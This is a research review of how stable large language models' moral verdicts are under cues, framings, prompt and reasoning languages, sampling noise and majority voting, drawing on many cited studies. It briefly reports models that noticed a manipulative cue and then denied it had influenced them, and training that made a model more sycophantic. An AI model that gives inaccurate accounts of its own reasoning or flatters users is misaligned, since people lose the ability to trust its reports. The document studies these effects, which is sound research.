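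Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give another argument for this explanation. When one model re-checked its verdict on a post, the others did so on the same post 85.2 percent of the time. The appendix puts the overall rate of re-checking at 85.6 percent. If that figure is right, 85.2 percent is about what chance would produce, and it isn't evidence that some posts prompt more re-checking than others. It would be strong evidence of a common cause if models re-checked in only 45.8 percent of traces.

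Most re-checking was also shallow. According to the appendix, 28.4 percent of traces contained a strong check, meaning one that could plausibly have changed the verdict, and 57.1 percent contained only a weak one. Half of Claude's traces had a strong check, compared with 14.0 percent of QwQ's, which often went back and forth between alternatives after a "but wait". In 58.3 percent of all traces, the model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before it had weighed both parties. That is fine in an easy case, but in a close one the first cue the model encounters may decide the verdict.

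Comparing repeated runs on the same post, some with re-checking and some without, would hold difficulty constant. Telling a model to re-check on a random half of the posts would test the effect more directly, as long as it was told to write an equal amount of other text on the rest.

### Cues that push towards one answer

Adding a remark that favours one side can show which way a model's verdict moves as well as how often it moves. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026, ICML), Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues gave models the same choice with no cue, with a cue for one option, and with the matching cue for the other. In their main task, the model decides which of two groups to save from death. The groups have one to ten members and differ in age, wealth, gender, nationality or handedness.

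The cues included a survey result, the user's own preference, an emotional appeal and a vague rumour about what people prefer. Others described what a thoughtful assistant would do, or identified the model as a member of one of the groups. The few-shot cue put three worked examples before the question, each with the smaller group chosen because of who its members were.

Blandfort and colleagues tested five models, one each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, with and without reasoning. To make Meta's Llama reason, they instructed it to think step by step. They also used two further benchmarks, DailyDilemmas and BBQ. DailyDilemmas contains everyday moral choices, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. In BBQ, models read a story and choose which of two people fits a description. The stories don't contain the answer, so the models' answers are guesses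 about people, not moral verdicts.

Adding a cue shifted the choice rate by an average of 15.0 points in the life-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the baseline without a cue shifted it by 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. These averages cover models with and without reasoning.

A model that seems impartial without a cue can still favor one group when given one. Without reasoning, Grok chose men and women about equally often in the life-saving task. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99 percent of the time.

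### What reasoning changed

Blandfort and colleagues measure a cue's strength by how much it changes the log-odds of the option it favours. If $f_0$ is how often a model chooses that option without the cue and $f_1$ how often with it, the strength is

$$s=\ln\frac{f_1}{1-f_1}-\ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}.$$

A rise from 60 to 80 percent gives $s\approx0.98$. A negative $s$ means the answers shifted against the cue. The table shows the average size of the shift, regardless of direction, for each model without and with reasoning. The last column is the share of statistically significant shifts that went against the cue. A provider fault kept Grok's reasoning mode out of the BBQ test.

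| Model | Life-saving task, shift in points | Life-saving task, log-odds | BBQ, log-odds | Life-saving task, backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22 → 22 | 1.42 → 1.46 | 1.00 → 1.84 | 3% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 → 7 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.48 → 0.64 | 75% → 27% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 → 12 | 1.22 → 0.85 | not tested | 30% → 12% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 → 18 | 1.56 → 1.11 | 0.86 → 1.24 | 10% → 6% |
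| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 → 12 | 1.88 → 0.57 | 0.89 → 0.71 | 25% → 7% |

Reasoning made four of the five models less sensitive to cues in the life-saving task when sensitivity is measured in log-odds, but only Grok and Llama when it is measured in percentage points. The two measures differ partly because reasoning changed the baseline. Reasoning models saved the larger group in 97 percent of conditions, compared with 82 percent for models that didn't reason. Each kind of person belonged to the larger group equally often, so a model that considers only numbers saves each kind close to 50 percent of the time. The average preference for the favoured kind therefore fell from 67 to 55 percent. A 15-point shift equals 0.81 in log-odds when it starts from 67 percent, but only 0.65 when it starts from 55 percent, so some of the apparent drop in sensitivity comes from the log-odds scale.

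Reasoning more clearly affected which cues worked. In the life-saving task, it weakened user preferences, emotional appeals and assigned identities by an average of 65 percent. On BBQ, it weakened the same cues by only 5 to 26 percent. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning weakens social pressure across benchmarks, but on DailyDilemmas, the benchmark closest to the questions people ask chatbots, it did not clearly reduce the cues' average effect.

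The effect of worked examples rose by 223 percent in the life-saving task and 251 percent on BBQ. In their reasoning traces, models discounted a user's wishes as irrelevant to fairness but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule, which may explain the increase. DeepSeek, for instance, inferred from examples about wealth that the task gave priority to rich people.

Following the examples is sometimes right, because developers often use examples to specify a task. A model asked to sort complaints by a company's rules, for instance, should learn those rules from the examples. But if a user wants to know whom it would be right to save, three earlier answers that favoured the rich are no moral reason to favour them again. It is unclear from the prompt whether the user wants the pattern continued or a moral judgement, and reasoning seems to have made the models more likely to assume there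 was a rule to find.

The size of this effect is less certain for Qwen. With reasoning on, it gave no valid answer in 61.3 percent of cases after worked examples that favoured the rich, and in 14.6 percent after examples that favoured the poor. Blandfort and colleagues calculated its choice rates from the valid answers alone. They also ran the models with built-in reasoning only at low effort, so the results may not hold for longer reasoning.

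Reasoning also made cues backfire less often. When models still moved against a cue, their traces often show them objecting to it as discriminatory and then overcorrecting. Blandfort and colleagues asked a sample of models afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had. In 78 percent of the significant backfires, the model identified the cue and denied that it had made a difference. A model's own account of its choice is therefore poor evidence that a cue did not affect its verdict.

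### Frames that name a moral theory

Some studies count a change of moral outlook as a change of framing. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, many of them absurd, from a website where the public votes on them. The system message either named no outlook or told the model that it was an ethics expert guided by one of nine, including utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duty) and family loyalty. The models pulled the lever in 82 percent of cases under utilitarianism, 66 percent with no named outlook and 31 percent under family loyalty.

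This 51-point range is not a presentation effect, because an adviser told to maximise total well-being should give different answers from one told to put family first. A model that answered the same under all ten prompts would be ignoring its instructions. The cues in the influence audit are different, because a statement that the user would be happy if the old were saved doesn't specify which moral standard to apply.

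Ding and colleagues also compared thinking and non-thinking versions of some models, and the thinking versions of Qwen and Gemini pulled the lever 7 percentage points more often. This figure describes their stance rather than their sensitivity to framing. If it refers to the 27 problems without a named outlook, it amounts to about two answers per model. The study collected one answer for each combination of model, problem and outlook, so it can't separate such a difference from noise.

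Its design could still test invariance with a small change. A model should reach the same verdicts whether it is told to follow utilitarianism or to choose whatever produces the greatest total well-being. If the verdicts differed, the wording of the instruction would be affecting them, and running both versions with thinking on and off would show whether reasoning reduces this effect.

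## The language of the prompt

Translating a dilemma changes its wording but is supposed to leave the case the same, so researchers test a model by giving it one dilemma in two languages and comparing the verdicts. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, describe a case in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the case in English and supported them when it did so in Chinese.

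A difference in verdicts between languages may have little to do with the model's moral outlook. For example, the translation may change the facts. Li and colleagues present an English and a Chinese sentence as equivalent in meaning. Both describe a sister-in-law who lives with her mother while the mother pays many of her bills, but the Chinese version adds that she is about sixty and "lies flat", slang for opting out of effort. The choice of translator may matter too. On posts from r/AmItheAsshole, models blamed the narrator 5.6 percentage points less often in Chinese than in English when DeepSeek R1 translated the posts, but only 2.6 points less often when Google Translate did, although chance could explain the difference between these gaps.

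A model may also be less competent in one of the languages. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the Defining Issues Test, which scores how much weight a person gives to general ethical principles when resolving a dilemma. All three scored substantially lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese.

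Finally, models fail to answer more often in some languages. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, asked twelve models which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, and accepted only "1" or "2". In English, 1 percent of sessions failed, compared with 38 percent in Arabic, partly because Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro blocked many Arabic prompts as dangerous. If the blocked prompts were the grimmer ones, the remaining Arabic answers would cover milder dilemmas than the English answers.

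### Self-driving cars in ten languages and in 107

Vida and colleagues tested twelve models on 6,500 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human decisions, using the experiment's translations into ten languages. Five models gave too few usable answers to analyse, and three others chose almost at random. The preferences of the remaining four varied with the language, but the languages didn't group together the way the corresponding human populations do. Some preferences hardly varied. For example, Llama 3 70B tended to save the smaller group, and to spare pets over people, in Western languages, Eastern languages and Spanish.

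The study compares cultures mainly by standardised scores, which show where a language group stands relative to the others but not how many points separate them. Wording within a single language could also reverse a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned towards saving fewer people in this study and towards saving more in an earlier English-only one, whose prompt asked which outcome was better for autonomous driving. Vida and colleagues suspect that the prompt caused the reversal but didn't test it. A gap between two languages could likewise come from a translator's choice of wording.

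Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, covered far more languages. They used Google Translate to put 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and presented each in both option orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. To keep the 19 models from evading the question, they wrote the start of each answer, so the model only had to complete a sentence about whom the car should save. Agreement with human preferences varied significantly between languages, but was about as good in minor languages as in major ones, so a shortage of training text doesn't seem to be the main cause of the variation.

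However, a model can agree with people and still change its verdicts with the language of the prompt. If it agreed perfectly with German speakers in German and with Swahili speakers in Swahili, it would give different verdicts wherever those two groups disagree.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares the moral verdicts and reasoning of 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The verdicts differed substantially between languages, but the reasoning was much more alike, with utilitarian considerations dominating in five of the six. If similar reasons accompany different verdicts, writing out the reasons may not be enough to make the verdicts agree.

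### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A prompt in Chinese usually leads to an answer in Chinese, so an ordinary comparison with an English prompt changes both the language a model reads and the language it reasons in. To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave nine reasoning models 847 Reddit posts and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark, each in English and in Chinese, and told the models which language to think in. Each model had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong. The shifts in the table are the averages they report, and the flip rates are averages of their figures for the nine models.

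| What changed | Shift in rate of blame, Reddit / Chinese dilemmas | Flip rate, Reddit / Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the story | 3.5 / 3.3 points | 18.3% / 16.1% |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 / 6.9 points | 17.8% / 13.1% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the first column of figures, where the language of reasoning matters about twice as much. The second shows that it flipped no more verdicts than the language of the story did. To see how both can be true, let $a$ be the share of cases in which a verdict changes from blaming the narrator to excusing them, and $b$ the share that changes the other way. Then

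$$\text{flip rate}=a+b,\qquad \text{shift in rate of blame}=|a-b|.$$

Reasoning in Chinese tended to make models more lenient. In 13,017 pairs of model verdicts on Reddit stories that differed only in the language of reasoning, 19.3 percent flipped, and 67.9 percent of the flips went from blame to excuse. About 13.1 percent of all pairs therefore moved from blame to excuse ($a$) and about 6.2 percent moved the other way ($b$), a net shift of 6.9 points. Reading the story in Chinese changed as many verdicts, but in both directions, so the changes largely cancelled out.

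The factor of two is less certain than the direction. The per-model blame rates in the paper's appendix give average shifts of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit posts, not 7.2 and 3.5. For Grok 4, they imply a shift of about 19 points from the language of reasoning, which is impossible on a fixed set of posts if only 12 percent of its verdicts flipped. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight models with Google's translations, three of them (Ernie, DeepSeek R1 and Nemotron) accounted for nearly all of the extra effect. In the other five, the language of the prompt and the language of reasoning had effects within about a point of each other.

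Some models also did not always follow the instruction. Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, reasoned in English about Chinese versions of the Reddit posts only 37 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 74 percent of the time. Among the six models that complied more than 90 percent of the time, the shifts were 5.2 points for reasoning and 3.5 for the story. Li and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither reasoned in Chinese at all, so a user who writes to either in Chinese gets a verdict based on reasoning in another language.

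The models' reasoning in each language may explain some of the difference. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters. A Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, but the models may also have considered less. The instruction told them, for example, to be "a native Chinese speaker", which invites them to adopt a persona as well as a language. Telling them to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

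Li and colleagues also compared the reasoning texts. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, 14.5 percent of verdicts still flipped. The rate fell to 2.9 percent only when the explanations given with the verdicts were also similar, which is hardly surprising, since each explanation gives reasons for its verdict.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* reports a much larger effect in one Claude Sonnet model deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike. The table shows how often the model launched when the prompt told it which language to reason in.

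| Language of the prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Switching the reasoning from English to Japanese cut launches by 56 points for the English prompt and 73 points for the Japanese one. Switching only the prompt to Japanese cut them by 30 points when the reasoning was in Japanese and by 13 points when it was in English, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. But the English prompt without any instruction about reasoning led to a launch 40 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to reason in Japanese left this rate almost unchanged at 37 percent, while an instruction to reason in English raised it by 53 points. Perhaps thinking harder about strategy favours a launch and Japanese counteracts this, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show that Japanese makes models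 more peaceful in general.

### Does reasoning bring the languages closer together?

None of these experiments switched reasoning on and off in the same model and counted how often its verdicts differed between languages. A literature search found no study that did so on moral questions. Li and colleagues note that their study lacks some controls, including a condition in which models give only a verdict.

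Two of the models they tested, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, produce no separate reasoning, which allows a rough comparison. Between the all-English and all-Chinese versions, these two flipped an average of 20.5 percent of verdicts on the Reddit posts and 17.3 percent on the Chinese dilemmas, compared with 21.0 and 18.2 percent for the nine reasoning models. The models differ in many other ways, but this gives no sign that reasoning makes verdicts steadier across languages.

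Having a model always reason in the same language probably wouldn't fix the problem. When only the story's language changed, the nine models still flipped 18.3 percent of their verdicts on the Reddit posts, compared with 21.0 percent when the language of reasoning changed too. Some of those flips are probably noise, because Li and colleagues turned off the models' random sampling, but that doesn't guarantee identical answers from models that run on outside providers' servers. They also ran each condition only once and didn't measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated.

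Reasoning in the user's own language lets the user check the reasoning, but it can make the answers worse. *MET* (2026), which proposes a way to train multilingual moral reasoning, forced the small model Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language without further training, and the model's score on a moral benchmark fell by an average of 2.17. The benchmark measures the quality of the answers, not their consistency between languages.

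### Should the language matter?

People who think that language is irrelevant to a moral verdict argue that the act is the same whichever language describes it. If two users describe the same family conflict, one in English and one in Chinese, and a model condemns the parents in one language and defends them in the other, it is wrong at least once. The users also have no way of knowing that they would have received a different verdict in another language.

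By contrast, Vida and colleagues treat language as a representation of cultural identity, which includes a group's values and norms. A person who asks in Chinese probably lives among people who follow Chinese customs, and those customs can be relevant to the verdict. In one of the Reddit posts, a woman's sister and brother-in-law are staying with her after losing their home to medical debts, and she tells them to stop showering together. An English verdict blamed her for burdening guests who were under extreme stress. The Chinese verdict sided with her, partly because sharing a bathroom "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture".

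Someone who believes in one morality for everybody can still accept that customs affect what counts as rude. But the relevant customs are those of the people in the story, and translating a post about an American family into Chinese doesn't change them. Vida and colleagues suggest stating the place in the prompt, for instance by telling a model that it is a self-driving car in Portugal. If both versions named the same place, a difference between the verdicts in the two languages would be much harder to defend.

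The defence also assumes that models adopt the norms of the community whose language they read, but the evidence is against this. None of Vida and colleagues' models reproduced the human cultural groupings. *One Model, Many Morals* found that the values models associated with a language only sparsely matched those of its speakers, and that English generally gave the best agreement with human judgments, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources. The defence also doesn't cover the language of reasoning, because a user who writes in English hasn't signalled that they belong to a Chinese community when a setting makes the model think in Chinese.

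Experiments show that the language of a dilemma can change people's verdicts even when it doesn't signal a community's norms. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave people the footbridge dilemma in their native language or a foreign one. Among 317 participants, 20 percent of those using their native language would push the man, compared with 33 percent of those using a foreign one. In a second experiment with 725 people, the figures were 18 and 44 percent. Language made no difference to whether they would pull the lever in the trolley problem (81 and 80 percent).

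The second experiment also tested whether Spanish or English carried norms of its own. Among native English speakers, 40 percent would push the man when asked in Spanish and 18 percent when asked in English. Among native Spanish speakers, 47 percent would push him when asked in English and 19 percent when asked in Spanish. The difference therefore came from the language being foreign. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian found the same pattern in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), but no sign that weaker emotions caused it. They proposed that people have less access to moral norms in a foreign language.

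Later studies found a smaller effect or none. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021, *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*) failed to reproduce the effect in two preregistered experiments with German speakers. In the first, which had 64 participants, 4 percent would push the man when asked in English and 17 percent when asked in German. This is the reverse of the earlier finding, but the difference could be due to chance. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023, *Meanness trumps language*) found no effect in 52 highly proficient speakers of Catalan and Spanish.

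Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled results from 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing the man, and not reliable for the others. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, cites another meta-analysis in which even the effect for direct harm was below the usual threshold for a small effect. Proficiency may explain part of the disagreement. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 experiments and found that the effect for direct harm was consistent among people with intermediate skill in the foreign language but inconsistent among those with high skill.

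Li and colleagues see a parallel between these findings and the leniency of models that reason in Chinese. But Costa and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, which isn't the same as excusing the narrator of a family quarrel. Whether a language is foreign to the model doesn't explain the models' results well either. Ernie comes from a Chinese company, yet its verdicts shifted the most of the nine models. It blamed the narrator in 54.9 percent of the Reddit posts when working entirely in English and in 30.9 percent when working entirely in Chinese.

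## Sample-to-sample variance and majority voting

Noise may cause some of the flips between languages. A common remedy for noise is to ask the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. This makes verdicts steadier in some cases, but in others it increases the effect of how the question is presented.

### Why one prompt gets several verdicts

A language model gives each possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls this draw. If only "yes" and "no" are in play, with scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, then at temperature $T$

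$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})/T}}.$$

If the logit for "yes" is one higher than the logit for "no", the model outputs "yes" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 92 percent at 0.4. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100 percent. Noise floors measured at different temperatures are therefore hard to compare. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at 0.4, while Huang sampled at 1, where the same preference produces less consistent answers.

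A model that reasons first makes a random draw at every token of its reasoning, so two runs can diverge early and reach different verdicts for different reasons. Users can't always prevent this by lowering the temperature. Huang notes that providers' reasoning models reject any setting other than the default of 1.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changing server load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason identical requests get different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users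 don't control which batch their request joins.

According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), these tiny differences matter when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied. When a model gives a one-word verdict, this happens in dilemmas where it is almost undecided. If the model reasons first, a near tie anywhere in its reasoning could be enough to change the verdict.

### Measuring disagreement between runs

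The simplest measure is how often repeated runs agree. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgments in healthcare, asked 19 model configurations each question ten times and recorded how often each gave its most common answer. The median ranged from 63 to 84 percent, depending on the question. This is well above chance, but by less than the study suggests. In ten random draws, the most common answer accounts on average for about 38 percent of answers on a five-point scale and 32 percent on a seven-point scale, while the study uses chance levels of 20 and 14 percent.

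Entropy takes the whole spread of answers into account. *SaGE* (2024) had already used an entropy measure to score the moral consistency of models without needing to know the correct answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts on each of 200 Reddit posts from each of their four models, and calculated the normalized entropy

$$NE=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $K=5$ is the number of possible verdicts and $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$. It is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs are spread evenly over all five verdicts. If 12 of 15 runs blame the narrator and 3 blame the other party, then

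$$NE=-\frac{0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2}{\ln5}\approx0.31.$$

A single dissenting run in 15 gives 0.15, and an even split between two verdicts gives 0.43.

The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Even when the average is low, a model's verdicts on some posts can be very unsettled. For example, GPT-4.1 would score 0.043 if it split evenly between two verdicts on one post in ten and never varied on the rest.

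Entropy doesn't depend on which verdict is more common. A model that says yes 60 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under another has the same entropy under both, so entropy alone can miss a presentation effect.

### Does noise predict flips?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether entropy predicts which verdicts will change when a post is altered. They calculated entropy from 14 of the 15 runs and counted flips against the remaining one, so no run entered both measures. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, without explaining the difference. Even at 0.49, entropy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in flip rates between posts.

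The correlation also doesn't show that unsettled verdicts are more sensitive to presentation, because some flips are noise, and noise is greatest where a model is unsure. At an entropy of 0.4, the predicted flip rate was 35 to 55 percent. As a rough check, if a model splits between two verdicts at that entropy, two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 45 percent of the time, so noise alone could explain most of those flips.

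At an entropy of 0.05, the predicted flip rate was 15 to 25 percent, although two identical runs would disagree only about 3 percent of the time. By this estimate, presentation clearly affects verdicts on posts where the model seems settled, but its effect on the unsettled ones is harder to see. Subtracting the rate at which identical runs disagree on each post from that post's flip rate, before calculating the correlation, would show whether unsettled verdicts are more sensitive.

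### Why voting works for mathematics

Self-consistency voting means sampling several reasoned answers to one prompt and returning the most frequent. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM 540B solved 74.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 56.5 percent when it reasoned once and always chose the most likely next token.

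Their explanation is that a hard problem can often be solved in several ways that all lead to the correct answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can therefore find the correct answer even if the model reaches it only 30 percent of the time, as long as the wrong answers are spread out.

When a verdict is yes or no, all wrong samples give the same answer, so majority voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time. If it is right 30 percent of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting made small models less accurate on most of a set of hard science problems.

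Reasoning can also make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched thinking on and off in two sizes of Qwen3 and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. With thinking on, the models made fewer mistakes, but in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. On hard science questions with four options, the chance of a match rose from 65 to 77 percent in the smaller model. Majority voting still closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score on one set of mathematics problems, with thinking on or off. But agreement between reasoned answers is weaker evidence that they are correct than it appears.

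Moral dilemmas raise a further problem, because people often disagree about which answer is correct. All the samples come from one model with one training history, so their agreement shows what that model usually says. A majority vote can be a useful estimate of that, but it doesn't show that the verdict is right, even if every moral question has a right answer that sound reasoning would converge on.

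### Voting on moral questions

In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), Ma, Mishra and colleagues tested voting on moral questions with agreed answers. Each question describes two actions, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and in the suburbs, and asks which is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. Google's Flan-PaLM 540B either answered directly, was told to think step by step, or explored "what if" versions of the case before answering. In half the tests, it first saw five solved examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

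| Prompt | One answer | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| Step by step, no examples | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| "What if" questions, no examples | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| Direct, five examples | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Step by step, five examples | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| "What if" questions, five examples | 72.7 | 80.5 |

Voting made direct answers less accurate, with or without examples. It also made step-by-step reasoning less accurate, unless the model had first seen examples of reasoning written by people. These results cover one old model and one task, and most of the changes are only three or four points. They also don't show whether a verdict stays the same when the wording changes. Still, questions with agreed answers should favour voting, and even there it clearly helped only with the human-written examples.

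Training can also make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment, according to *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). The researchers trained a Google DeepMind model to write moral arguments, using its own ratings of their quality as the reward. Two variations on the training made the model's judgments just as steady when the order changed, but made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to go along with the user. Majority voting also aims only at consistency, so the same objection applies to it.

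### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model says yes to an act with probability $p$ under a given wording. A majority of $n$ samples, with $n$ odd, says yes with probability

$$q=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If two wordings have majority probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, their majority verdicts disagree with probability $q_1(1-q_2)+q_2(1-q_1)$. The table compares a pair of wordings whose probabilities are on opposite sides of one half with a pair whose probabilities are on the same side.

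| Samples per verdict | Yes 60% under one wording, 40% under the other | Yes 80% under one wording, 70% under the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 38% |
| 5 | 57% | 20% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |
| 51 | 86% | under 1% |

If a model answers yes in 80 percent of samples under one wording and 70 percent under another, a majority vote over more samples makes yes win more reliably under both. If the rates are 60 and 40 percent, a larger vote more reliably gives yes under the first wording and no under the second, so the verdicts disagree more often.

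With single answers, two runs of the same wording disagree 48 percent of the time, and changing the wording adds only 4 points to this noise floor. With majorities of 15, the noise floor falls to 34 percent, but changing the wording adds 33 points. Voting removes some of the noise that hid the effect of the wording and turns a modest lean toward one answer into a strong one.

Majority voting could easily increase disagreement between settings in practice. In the nuclear-strike experiment, the launch rates for an English prompt were 93 percent with English reasoning and 37 percent with Japanese reasoning. Single decisions from the two settings would disagree about 61 percent of the time, while majority votes over 15 decisions from each would disagree about 85 percent of the time.

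Voting can also hide a large effect. If a model says yes 95 percent of the time under one wording and 65 percent under another, a majority vote over many samples will almost always be yes under both. Anyone who saw only the majority verdicts would conclude that the wording didn't matter, although it changed the rate of yes answers by 30 percentage points.

Longer reasoning can have a similar effect to taking a majority vote over repeated answers to the same prompt. In the experiment on gambles, it removed most of the random variation but only about a fifth of the systematic conflict between the model's choices and the prices it gave. A team that measured only agreement between repeated runs would see a large improvement and miss most of the remaining inconsistency.

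With more than two possible verdicts, a vote can also end without a winner. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded 40 posts because all three runs disagreed in some cases, so their flip rates leave out some of the posts with the least consistent verdicts.

### Voting across wordings and orders

A vote can combine answers to different presentations of the same question. Suppose a model endorses an act 90 percent of the time when asked whether to do it, and 40 percent of the time when asked whether to refrain. With 15 samples under each wording, the two majorities would disagree about 79 percent of the time. If a system instead took 15 samples under both wordings, whichever one the user chose, and pooled all 30, an average of 65 percent would favour the act. Two such pooled votes would disagree only about 5 percent of the time, with ties broken at random.

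Huang uses the same idea to separate a model's stance from its bias. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of endorsing a course under two mirrored forms of a question, then

$$z=p_++p_--1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-.$$

Here $z$ estimates the stance, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $b$ measures how strongly the form pulls the answer. In the example above, $z$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.5. This pull adds to $p_+$ and subtracts from $p_-$, so it largely cancels in $z$. If option order could also matter, the pool needs equal numbers of samples from each combination of wording and order.

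A fixed number of samples usually does more good spread over several forms than spent on one. With $F$ forms and $r$ samples of each, the variance of the pooled average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{form}}}{F}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{Fr}.$$

Repeating one form of a question reduces only the noise. Suppose differences between forms contribute 90 units of variance and noise contributes 10, similar to the proportions in Huang's ratings. Averaging 24 samples of one form leaves a variance of 90.4, whereas averaging one sample from each of 24 forms leaves 4.2. Repeated samples often add nothing. In Huang's ratings, 40 percent of the repeated questions got the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1.

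Some evidence also suggests that the pooled answer reflects a real tendency of the model. Huang had the models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify them. Across dilemmas, the median correlation between these decisions and the pooled stance was 0.87. The free-text version had no yes/no or lettered options to influence the answers, so a shared answer format is unlikely to explain the agreement.

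Pooling answers across different forms of a question cancels only the biases that those forms push in opposite directions. Swapping the option order and the answer labels does not remove what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for giving the affirmative verdict whatever word expresses it. Cancelling that requires asking the opposite question equally often. A model that favours inaction under every wording will also favour it after pooling, unless some versions switch the default, and people disagree about whether switching the default should matter.

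Pooling is also easier in a benchmark than in a chatbot. A researcher can write the mirrored questions in advance, but a chatbot that receives a long story about a quarrel would have to rewrite it, possibly with another model. When Gemini rewrote posts for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, it removed a potentially relevant fact from at least one of them.

Pooling answers across two wordings cannot produce a verdict if the average rate of yes answers is exactly one half. If a model answers yes 60 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under the other, the pooled vote is a coin toss. The wording would no longer determine the answer, but the user would still get a different answer half the time.

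### Reporting a split

A system could report the split instead of choosing a side. A user who learned that the model recommended reporting a colleague in 9 of 16 runs could treat that advice with more caution than if all 16 had agreed. But the same total might mean that the runs were almost evenly split under both wordings, or that the model recommended reporting in all eight runs under one wording and only one of eight under the other. Only a breakdown by wording would show whether the advice depended on how the user asked.

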